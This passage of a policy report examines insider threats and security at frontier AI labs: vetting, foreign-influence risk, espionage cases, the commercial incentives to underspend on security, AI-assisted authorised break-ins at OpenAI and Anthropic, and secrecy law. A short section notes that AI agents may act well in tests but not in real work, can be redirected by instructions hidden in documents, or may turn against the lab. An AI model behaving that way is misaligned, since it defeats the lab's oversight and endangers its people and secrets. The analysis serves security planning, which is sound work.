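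Most frontier researchers in the US likely come from abroad, but neither source shows how many non-citizens can access a particular lab's secrets. MacroPolo's count includes universities, and some of the people with Chinese degrees may now be American citizens. Almost no non-citizens can access secrets at an American intelligence agency, because normally only citizens can hold a clearance.

### Family pressure

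Harris and Harris argue that researchers' ties to China give its Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, a way into the labs. In a year-long investigation, they interviewed more than 100 people, including former intelligence officers who had worked against Chinese espionage. These officers described pressure that begins with small penalties, such as limiting the medical care or career of a relative in China. If the researcher still refuses to help, the state may seize property, imprison relatives or threaten the researcher in the United States.

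Pressure through relatives abroad is a serious problem because it could work on an honest employee who has no debts and no grievance against the lab. A lab can't prevent it by paying its researchers well. But most of the evidence comes from Harris and Harris's unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell how often it happens. One former official told them that during a power cut near Berkeley, Chinese students were terrified that if they missed a compulsory online check-in, a mother might not get her insulin. The story is secondhand and concerns students, so it is weak evidence about lab researchers.

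Harris and Harris call the work of foreign researchers invaluable and don't propose excluding them. They also say China pressures some American citizens of Chinese origin. By their own account, then, citizenship is a poor guide to who is vulnerable. It would make more sense to ask whether a person has close relatives or property within a hostile state's reach.

### Whether excluding foreigners would help

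Some of the worst insiders at American agencies, such as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, were citizens with clearances. These cases show that citizenship and a clearance don't make somebody safe. Opponents of excluding foreign nationals often cite them, but they are weaker evidence against exclusion than they seem. Agencies give almost nobody except vetted citizens access to their most important secrets, so nearly everyone who betrays those secrets will be a vetted citizen, however risky foreign staff might be.

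Foreign staff could be riskier as a group even though nationality is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 citizens and 1,000 foreign nationals, and that one of the citizens and five of the foreign nationals would pass secrets to a hostile state. A manager who suspected a foreign colleague only because of nationality would be wrong 99.5 percent of the time. Dismissing all the foreign nationals would remove five of the six spies, but also 995 loyal employees.

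The hostile state would also respond by trying harder to recruit citizens. Saudi Arabia's operation at Twitter suggests that a foreign service can use both citizens and foreign nationals. FOX59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019) reports that Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi national, and Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, were charged for allegedly collecting information about critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) quotes trial evidence that a Saudi official had given him a watch he valued at $42,000 and two payments of $100,000.

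Abouammo's motive was apparently money, which can tempt people of any nationality. But by the time prosecutors announced the charges, Alzabarah was believed to be in Saudi Arabia, out of reach of American courts. A foreign national with a safe country to return to may have less reason to fear prosecution, which is a reason to treat some foreign staff as a higher risk.

The strongest argument against excluding foreign nationals is that it would harm the lab's research. In the earlier example of a lab and its rival, a lab that slowed to half speed lost its entire lead even if nobody stole anything. Dismissing half the researchers could slow the lab that much, and some of them might then work for the rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, is a precedent. The US government revoked his clearance in 1950 because it suspected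 him of communist sympathies. He returned to China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

Harris and Harris would rather find a way to vet foreign researchers and let them in. They suggest expanding the Limited Access Authorization, which US national laboratories use to give non-citizens access to some classified information. This seems better than a ban if vetting can identify people vulnerable to pressure.

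### What agency vetting involves

The *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a US government explainer, defines vetting as making and maintaining a "trust determination". The agency first decides how much damage someone in a given job could do, which determines how deeply it investigates them.

Applicants for a clearance fill in Standard Form 86, which is more than 100 pages long. On it they report where they have lived and worked, whom they know abroad, where they have travelled, and whether they have had debts, criminal charges or drug problems. Investigators use the answers as the starting point for record checks and interviews. Some agencies add a polygraph test, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions.

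Officials weigh vetting results under 13 headings, including foreign influence, money problems and past mishandling of protected information. A relative abroad doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials consider how close the two are, which country the relative lives in, and whether its government could exploit the relationship.

People also change after they are hired. The US government used to reinvestigate holders of Top Secret clearances about every five years, so a new debt or foreign contact could go unnoticed for years. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, automated systems check criminal, financial and other records continuously. The *TW 2.0 Implementation Strategy* (2022) also replaces five levels of investigation with three.

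Investigating every recruit for months before they start would be hard at the pace AI labs hire. Anthropic added about 208 people a month on average between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If each had needed a six-month investigation before starting, about 1,250 recruits would have been waiting at any time. A lab could avoid most of this delay by investigating only the few who need access to its most important secrets.

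### How well vetting works

Nobody knows how many spies vetting has kept out, because people who are rejected, or never apply, don't get the chance to steal anything. The known traitors are all cases where vetting failed, so judging it by them alone would make it look worse than it is.

The evidence about the quality of the investigations is better. In 2014 the US Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private company doing background checks for the government, of passing off at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete between 2008 and 2012. Harris and Harris add that even a properly completed Top Secret investigation misses useful information. Their sources said investigators ignore much of what is publicly available online, don't search foreign sources in the original language, and can miss a criminal record in a county where the applicant used to live.

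Scientists have studied the polygraph more than any other part of vetting. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence supports for real screening, and compared two pass marks.

| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
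|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to spare most innocent people | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

Spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate test flags far more innocent people than guilty ones. An agency that dismissed everyone who failed a polygraph at a sensitive setting would lose 16 percent of its staff and still keep two spies. At a less sensitive setting, it would dismiss fewer people but keep eight spies. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

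The polygraph can still be useful, because people who believe in it sometimes confess or decide not to apply. US law prevents most private employers from using it, but on this evidence that hurts the labs less than they might think. They are hurt more by having no equivalent of the government's records on foreign intelligence officers and their contacts.

### When hackers stole the vetting files

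Vetting also creates a collection of secrets that would be very useful to spies. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most of the government's background investigations, announced that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

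American officials blamed China, which denied that its government was responsible. A 2016 report by the US House oversight committee found that the hackers had used a contractor's login details and removed the background files in the summer of 2014, months before anybody noticed. Stronger login checks, which the agency had been slow to introduce, could have stopped them.

The forms would have shown a foreign intelligence service who had money problems, had been treated for mental illness, or had family abroad. The stolen files could also help to identify spies. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn some officers from the US embassy in Beijing. The files did not include the CIA's own staff records, so China could compare the State Department employees listed in them with the people working at the embassy. Anyone missing from the files might belong to the CIA.

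A lab that copied the government's vetting would face the same danger on a smaller scale. If it kept 130 pages of text on each of 5,300 employees, the files would total about 2 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in under 20 seconds over a gigabit connection. A foreign intelligence service could use them to decide which researchers to approach and how to pressure them. The lab would need to guard the files almost as carefully as its research, preferably on a system with no network connection, and delete whatever it no longer needed.

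### Staff tiers in the SL5 draft

In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues try to match a government clearance as closely as a private company can. They sort every job at a lab into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the most important models and the systems that protect them. Everybody completes a "Private SF-86", a version of the government form that relies only on sources a company can legally use.

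| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form, periodic criminal checks, audits of accounts; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Standard confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring and more frequent screening | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel, accepting that sensitive actions need two people |
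| SenL-5 | Interviews, intensive monitoring, new screening every 13 months | Special rules for people who look after the weights, restrictions after leaving |

Only SenL-5 staff can enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be SenL-5 staff.

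This two-person rule partly makes up for weak vetting. If a lab has 50 such people and each has a 1 percent chance of working for a foreign state, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one does, but only a 9 percent chance that at least two do. Even then, the two would have to find each other and work together on an operation, which the lab can make harder by changing the pairs at random. But the rule doesn't protect algorithmic insights, because a researcher can repeat a method to somebody at home without a colleague's approval.

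The draft leaves the details of the restrictions on former staff to a separate document. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to join a rival. Even an enforceable ban would do little to stop a former employee from talking to a foreign intelligence officer.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against the strongest states. They leave the question open and suggest that labs may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. They also don't know how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to the same standard. Vetting is therefore least certain for the people who most worry its critics, and they could be a large share of a lab's researchers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security among the five main tasks of a proposed national programme.

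### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 to study, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and became a permanent resident in 2021. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.

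While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he also had an intern use his Google badge so he would appear to be at the office while he was in China. Prosecutors said he never told Google about either company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge overturned all seven espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence couldn't prove that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. Ding was appealing by October, when the US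 State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case is now one of theft by an employee who wanted to start a business. It is therefore poor evidence that China forces researchers to spy, although a state could still have benefited from the files. It is also of little use for judging the security of model weights. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages of stolen material, which would take up about 6 megabytes as plain text, far too little for a limit on outbound data to stop.

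A background check in 2019 would probably not have stopped Ding, because he took the first file three years later. Later checks would have had a better chance of stopping him. The SL5 draft would have required staff at SenL-3 or above to report foreign contacts and would have restricted second jobs. Ding hid his outside work, so the lab would also have needed to verify what he reported.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

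Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026 on a charge of using or trying to use an electronic device to intercept conversations, which carries a sentence of up to five years. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case had not reached trial by late November. Alfozan studied at MIT and worked at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2025.

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid a recorder behind a television in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used for confidential meetings. Company staff found it on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the criminal complaint also alleges that he wasn't authorised to enter the room, that cameras filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff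 found a similar device in his bag later that day.

OpenAI dismissed the Saudi engineer and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). On 19 October a judge refused to release him before trial. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had told the court he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The Indian Express adds that the royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia.

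The government had suggested foreign espionage, but in November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They also said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that on 24 November the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at that point. His trial was due to begin on 20 January, though his lawyers planned to ask for a delay.

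The charge may fail, and even a conviction would not show that a foreign state was involved. But RAND's experts had already listed the alleged method, planting a recorder inside the building. If the allegations are true, an employee with no right to attend the meetings could still have recorded them, and no limit on access to the weights would have prevented it. Staff reportedly found the recorder after only about two days, so OpenAI's physical checks may have worked better than its control over who entered the room.

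### AI agents with staff access

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, can have much the same access to a lab's code and documents as its employees. Nobody designed security clearances for them. An agent has no relatives, debts or former employers to investigate, though a lab can test it in thousands of staged situations, which it could never do with a person. An agent that behaves well in those tests may not do so in real work, especially if an outsider hides instructions in a document it reads. Copies of one model tend to share weaknesses, so having two copies approve each other's actions gives much less protection than having two people do so. Thiergart and colleagues recognise models that turn against the lab, or that an attacker has compromised, as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically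 for them. Intelligence agencies will face the same problem as they adopt agents, and their long experience of vetting people will probably help them little.

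## Commercial competition and the labs' present security

Interviewing recruits, dividing research into compartments and keeping models off the internet would slow a lab down while its competitors carried on. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense, according to The Indian Express. An intelligence agency doesn't lose customers to a rival when it slows down. So even if a lab's weights are easier to protect than an agency's secrets, the lab may have less reason to protect them.

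### Why a lab might buy too little security

Brundage thinks security hurts the labs more by slowing their work than through direct costs such as hardware and extra staff. If fewer employees can reach the weights, for example, fewer can help to improve the model. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the labs' security, told the Financial Times that stronger protection would slow development and have a real economic cost, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*.

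Delay matters because labs' leads are short. In 2025 Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A lab with a three-month lead that worked 10 percent slower than its rival would lose the lead in 30 months. At half its rival's speed, it would lose the lead in six. If every lab slowed down equally, none would lose its place, but no lab can arrange that alone.

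Much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the lab. In December 2026, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). The NSA warned that an adversary who stole these discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread, according to Daily Sabah. Banks and governments would suffer most of the damage if the software were stolen.

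Suppose the theft of a model would cost the lab $2 billion and everybody else $18 billion. A security measure would reduce the chance of theft by 5 percentage points a year, but the delay it causes would cost the lab $300 million a year. The measure is worth $1 billion a year to everyone together (5 percent of $20 billion) but only $100 million to the lab, so a lab that considered only its own interests would reject it.

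The lab has even less reason to pay for the measure if a theft might never become public. Brundage points out that a company can suffer a breach that harms its users and national security without facing any consequences itself. If the lab expected half of all thefts to stay hidden and cost it nothing, the measure would be worth only $50 million to it.

A lab left to itself would therefore buy less security than the public would want, even if its managers were careful and well informed. Nicholas Leiserson, a cybersecurity policy expert, says in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the labs are deciding how much risk the rest of society takes. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, who used to lead intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the labs should "be required to do a lot more".

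### Reasons for a lab to spend more

A lab also has a selfish reason to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A thief who sold access to a stolen copy could take the lab's customers without having paid for the training. This gives the lab a strong motive to keep out criminals and competitors, but a weaker one to keep out a foreign intelligence service, which might secretly use the model to break into computers without costing the lab any sales.

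If commercial motives mostly determine which defences labs buy, those defences should be much better against criminals than against states. Outside assessments suggest that they are. But this only weakly supports the incentive argument, because states are also much harder to stop.

Investors might punish a lab for a breach, especially while it is preparing to go public, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* calls a leak of sensitive data a bad signal for a company in that position. However, The Indian Express reports that extra security could also complicate the share sales by delaying the technology. Investors would notice a delay immediately but might never find out that a spy had succeeded.

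Shared research could reduce the burden of security for every lab. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services and made security stronger and more convenient. He also notes that countries with better controls on nuclear weapons help others to secure theirs, because almost nobody benefits from a stolen bomb. A shared design saves each lab from inventing its own, but it can't remove all the delay, such as the wait for a second person when two people must approve every copy of the weights.

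### The same trade-off inside agencies

Agencies also give up some secrecy so that people can use the information they hold. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that American agencies had failed to share information that might have helped stop the hijackers. It called for a culture of "need to share" to replace "need to know". The government made more information available across departments, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic messages from a shared network. The State Department then cut that network's access to its message database.

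An intelligence agency may miss an attack if it shares too little and lose its secrets if it shares too much. The public suffers most of the harm in both cases, so the agency has some reason to balance the two risks as the public would. A lab has less reason to do so, because it bears the losses when security delays its work but only part of the harm from theft.

Still, an organisation can neglect security without commercial pressure. The CIA's review of the Vault 7 leak found that the agency's hacking unit had put building new tools ahead of securing its own systems. DePue makes much the same complaint about AI leaders.

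### How secure OpenAI and Anthropic are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. According to a Reuters summary carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the claim, and neither company immediately replied to its request for comment.

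Rosen supported the assessment under her own name, saying that the two labs were "not even fully" at SL3. According to Gupta, Anthropic answered that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Anthropic didn't dispute the rating in this reply. The rating is still a matter of judgement, because RAND offers its levels as guidelines and nobody has to pass an official test.

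If the report is right, the labs are vulnerable to many more attackers than the pessimists' argument requires. That argument concerns top-priority operations, which are rare. A lab at SL3 might not stop operations in the class below, OC4, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 of these a year. A state could therefore attack such a lab without making it a top priority.

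Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. The company acknowledged in August that the protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It added that no other leading developer could stop these attackers either.

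Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. RAND's level is meant to stop insiders in general, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy counted people as sophisticated insiders if they had standing access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. That group includes the employees who could most easily take the weights.

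The company lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outbound data, two-person approval for access, and hourly identity checks for privileged users. It withheld its caveats on six of them from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work. It expects protecting the weights to become harder, partly because it keeps adding computers run by different providers, some with weaker security than others.

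Anthropic recommends a higher security standard than the one it claims to meet. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company wants the whole industry to meet RAND's SL4 standard and protect models against insiders, including the chief executive. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic plans "moonshot R&D for security" against the best-resourced attackers, as quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

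OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily to protect itself against insiders, criminals and states. In that statement, she did not claim that its defences would stop them.

### What reaching SL3 would take

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, lists 262 controls for reaching that level. RAND adapted them from the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and they cover 31 attack routes that it considers highly feasible. It expects a lab to be able to introduce them in stages within six to 12 months, so a lab that started on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027.

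The list should make claims about SL3 easier to check, since an assessor can go through the controls one by one. But a simple count could mislead, because a lab with 250 of the 262 controls might still lack the one that would have stopped a particular thief.

In 2024 RAND named seven priorities for protecting model weights, such as keeping copies on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. It found that labs had not widely adopted any of them, though all were feasible within a year. Two and a half years later, two of the richest labs had reportedly still not clearly reached SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels.

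That is some evidence for the incentive argument, because the labs could afford the work and RAND did not think it needed new technology. RAND's timetable might also have been too optimistic. The labs grew very quickly over the same period, so they had to extend security to new staff and data centres while still improving it for the existing ones.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

A Reuters investigation published in November 2026 describes how competition may have affected security at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about their concerns, according to The Indian Express, which carried the story.

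One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. RAND recommends almost the opposite, which is to keep algorithmic insights in separate compartments. The store was so large and complicated that a spy might once have struggled to find anything useful, but an AI agent can now search it.

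OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, a site for storing code. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always check whether the changes had made them less secure.

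OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It said the shared store contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. So the account mainly concerns algorithmic insights, and some of it describes past practice. The sources are anonymous, and people who lost an internal argument may remember the other side as more careless than it was.

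In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar effort across the company, which began in early April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

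These transfers are the best evidence against a strong version of the incentive argument, that a lab would never accept delay to improve security. Anthropic began them before its embarrassing security incidents in July, so it was not simply responding to bad publicity. It said that Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. But most of the reassigned teams had met their goals by early summer and could return to their usual work. A few months of delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the permanent restrictions SL5 would require.

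### Break-ins with help from AI

In late July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models to break into OpenAI accounts through a flaw in outside software that OpenAI used for its community forum. The first Claude model they tried helped find the flaw but couldn't exploit it. Anthropic released a more capable model that night, and by the next day the researchers could enter the ChatGPT accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees, CBS News reports.

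From there they reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared code repository. This supports the employees' complaint that one person's access could expose a great deal. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* reports that the test was authorised, that the researchers did not steal source code, and that OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI thanked them, cancelled the affected logins and reduced what a forum login could do.

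Cathedral, a startup that sells cybersecurity services to the US government, reported a similar break-in at Anthropic in October. Cathedral's staff attacked Anthropic's own software for several days without success. Its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, which relays a Washington Post report.

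Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and had not accessed source code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company ended the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's testing programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious.

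Both groups got in through a supplier's software and reached the kind of information that is hardest to guard, such as code and staff conversations. Neither reached the weights. This fits Brundage's view that a lab can isolate its weights much more easily than its ideas. РБК-Україна's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that a developer who resigned from Anthropic in September had criticised it for discussing critical work on Slack.

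An unnamed Trump administration official argued that if a new company could get into Anthropic, Chinese hackers would have little difficulty. That is reasonable for the systems Cathedral entered, but it doesn't show that the hackers could remove a terabyte of weights from a better-guarded part of Anthropic.

The speed of the attacks is more worrying. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron estimated that he would have needed two to three months working alone without AI, while the three-person team finished in less than three days. The team therefore used at most nine person-days instead of 60 to 90, so each researcher worked roughly seven to ten times as fast. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes the same trend among real attackers, who can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

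RAND's attacker classes depend heavily on the number of people involved. Ten criminals who each worked ten times as fast could do as much as the 100 specialists in an OC4 operation, and a lab that had prepared for SL3 might not stop them. The criminals would still lack a state's other resources, such as the ability to intercept communications. The tenfold figure is one hacker's guess about one break-in, and his company sells security services. Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic, for example, has its models search for weaknesses in its own test environments.

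### No confirmed theft of weights

By December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed that an outsider had broken into a leading lab and stolen secret weights. The LLaMA and Mistral files leaked through people the developers had already given access. OpenAI and Anthropic say that none of the 2026 intrusions described here reached their weights.

This clean record is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a theft could easily stay hidden. The lab would still have its own copy, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Companies also don't always disclose the breaches they know about. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI told its staff that year, but the public found out only in 2024.

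Labs may also fail to notice misuse of their own systems. In early 2026 a few contractors working for Anthropic's suppliers obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Their access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip and stopped them within 90 minutes. The contractors could only use the model, and nobody took its weights.

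To see how much the lack of publicly known thefts should count as evidence of good security, suppose that labs are either well defended, with a 1 percent chance of theft a year, or badly defended, with a 30 percent chance. Both seem equally likely at first. Three labs then go three years without a publicly known theft.

| Share of thefts that become public | Chance of no public theft if well defended | Chance of no public theft if badly defended | Revised chance that the labs are well defended |
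|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 4% | 96% |
| 50% | 96% | 23% | 80% |
| 10% | 99% | 76% | 57% |

Three years without a reported theft would be very reassuring if every theft became public. If only a tenth did, those years would raise the chance that the labs are well defended from 50 to just 57 percent. Nobody knows what share of thefts becomes public. The lack of reports is slightly more likely if the labs are secure, so it isn't evidence that secret thefts have happened.

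Strong attackers may also not have tried very hard yet. A state had less reason to steal the weights of the models released so far if it could download an open model a few months later or distil a closed one cheaply. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as labs check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

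## Secrecy law and counterintelligence

Even a lab that spends heavily on security lacks powers that the state gives an intelligence agency. A lab can't have an employee imprisoned for describing a secret to a reporter, and it can't tap a foreign intelligence officer's phone or expel him from the country. These powers matter more for protecting algorithmic insights than model weights, because hardware can keep a terabyte of weights inside a building, but only loyalty or fear of the consequences will keep a researcher from revealing a method.

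| Power | American intelligence agency | American AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a leak to the press or a friend | Up to 10 years in prison | Usually only a lawsuit |
| Punishing a transfer to a foreign government | Up to life in prison, or death in some cases | Up to 15 years in prison |
| Controlling what former staff publish | Official review for life | Confidentiality agreement |
| Polygraph tests | Routine at some agencies | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
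| Hiring only citizens | Normal | Usually illegal |
| Investigating a suspect | Wiretaps and searches, through the FBI and the courts | Monitoring of the lab's own systems and premises |
| Dealing with a foreign spy | Arrest or expulsion | A call to the FBI |

### What prosecutors have to prove

Classification is an official's decision that releasing certain information would damage national security. Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. A training method that a lab develops with its own money falls outside the order, no matter how useful it would be to a foreign state.

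Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. No American law treats AI models this way.

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give defence information to somebody not entitled to it, if the leaker has reason to believe the information could be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The law applies even to leakers who don't want money and don't work for a foreign government. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to five years and three months for sending one classified report to a news site.

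Labs rely instead on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which punishes the theft of a trade secret with up to ten years in prison. Most leaks of government secrets carry about the same penalty, but prosecutors have more to prove in a trade secret case. They must show that the thief meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner. A researcher who describes a method to impress friends, or posts it online because he believes in open science, may not have committed this crime.

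The heavier charge of economic espionage, which failed against Linwei Ding, requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret. If a lab kept a method where most of its engineers could read it, a defence lawyer could argue that the lab had not taken such measures.

CIA officers agree to submit anything they write about their work for official review for the rest of their lives. Frank Snepp, a former officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without permission. In 1980 the US Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. A lab can sue a former employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it has no equivalent right to approve what he writes. Lacking that right probably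 does the lab little harm, because most of its secrets go out of date within a few years.

### Export controls

Export controls could give labs stronger protection than trade-secret law, since a deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison. They can apply even when nothing leaves the country, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export. But the government decides what to control, and labs must obey the controls too.

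On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

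The order shows that the American government can already restrict who uses a private model without classifying it. But that power is blunt. The order treated a foreign researcher at Anthropic the same as any foreign customer, and it did nothing directly to make the weights harder to steal.

### What labs may not ask of their staff

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most private employers from using lie detectors. A lab investigating a specific loss, such as one from suspected industrial espionage, may still ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to what was lost and the lab has reasonable grounds to suspect them.

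Rules on citizenship matter more than the polygraph ban. US immigration law forbids most employers from preferring citizens over refugees or recent permanent residents when they hire. It gives less protection to people on temporary visas, but civil rights law still forbids a lab from rejecting anybody because they were born in a particular country, such as China. A lab can ask all applicants for a sensitive job about their ties to foreign governments.

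The rules against polygraphing staff and limiting jobs to citizens both have exceptions for work that the government controls. Several security agencies can polygraph their contractors' staff, and a company can limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Doing classified work would therefore remove some of the legal differences between a lab and an intelligence agency, at least for the staff involved.

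Congress could also write rules for labs that have no government contract. Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law for AI staff with sensitive access, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Private companies run most American nuclear power stations, but federal rules require them to investigate workers' backgrounds, conduct psychological assessments and watch for changes in behaviour. The FBI checks the workers' fingerprints. These checks come much closer to a security clearance than anything a lab can do alone.

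Since 1872, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has refused to enforce most noncompete agreements. Since 2024, state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce them. The state's courts won't stop a researcher from joining a rival on the grounds that he would inevitably use his old employer's secrets there. Former intelligence officers can take private jobs too, but Congress has restricted their work for foreign governments.

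### Disclosures the law protects or requires

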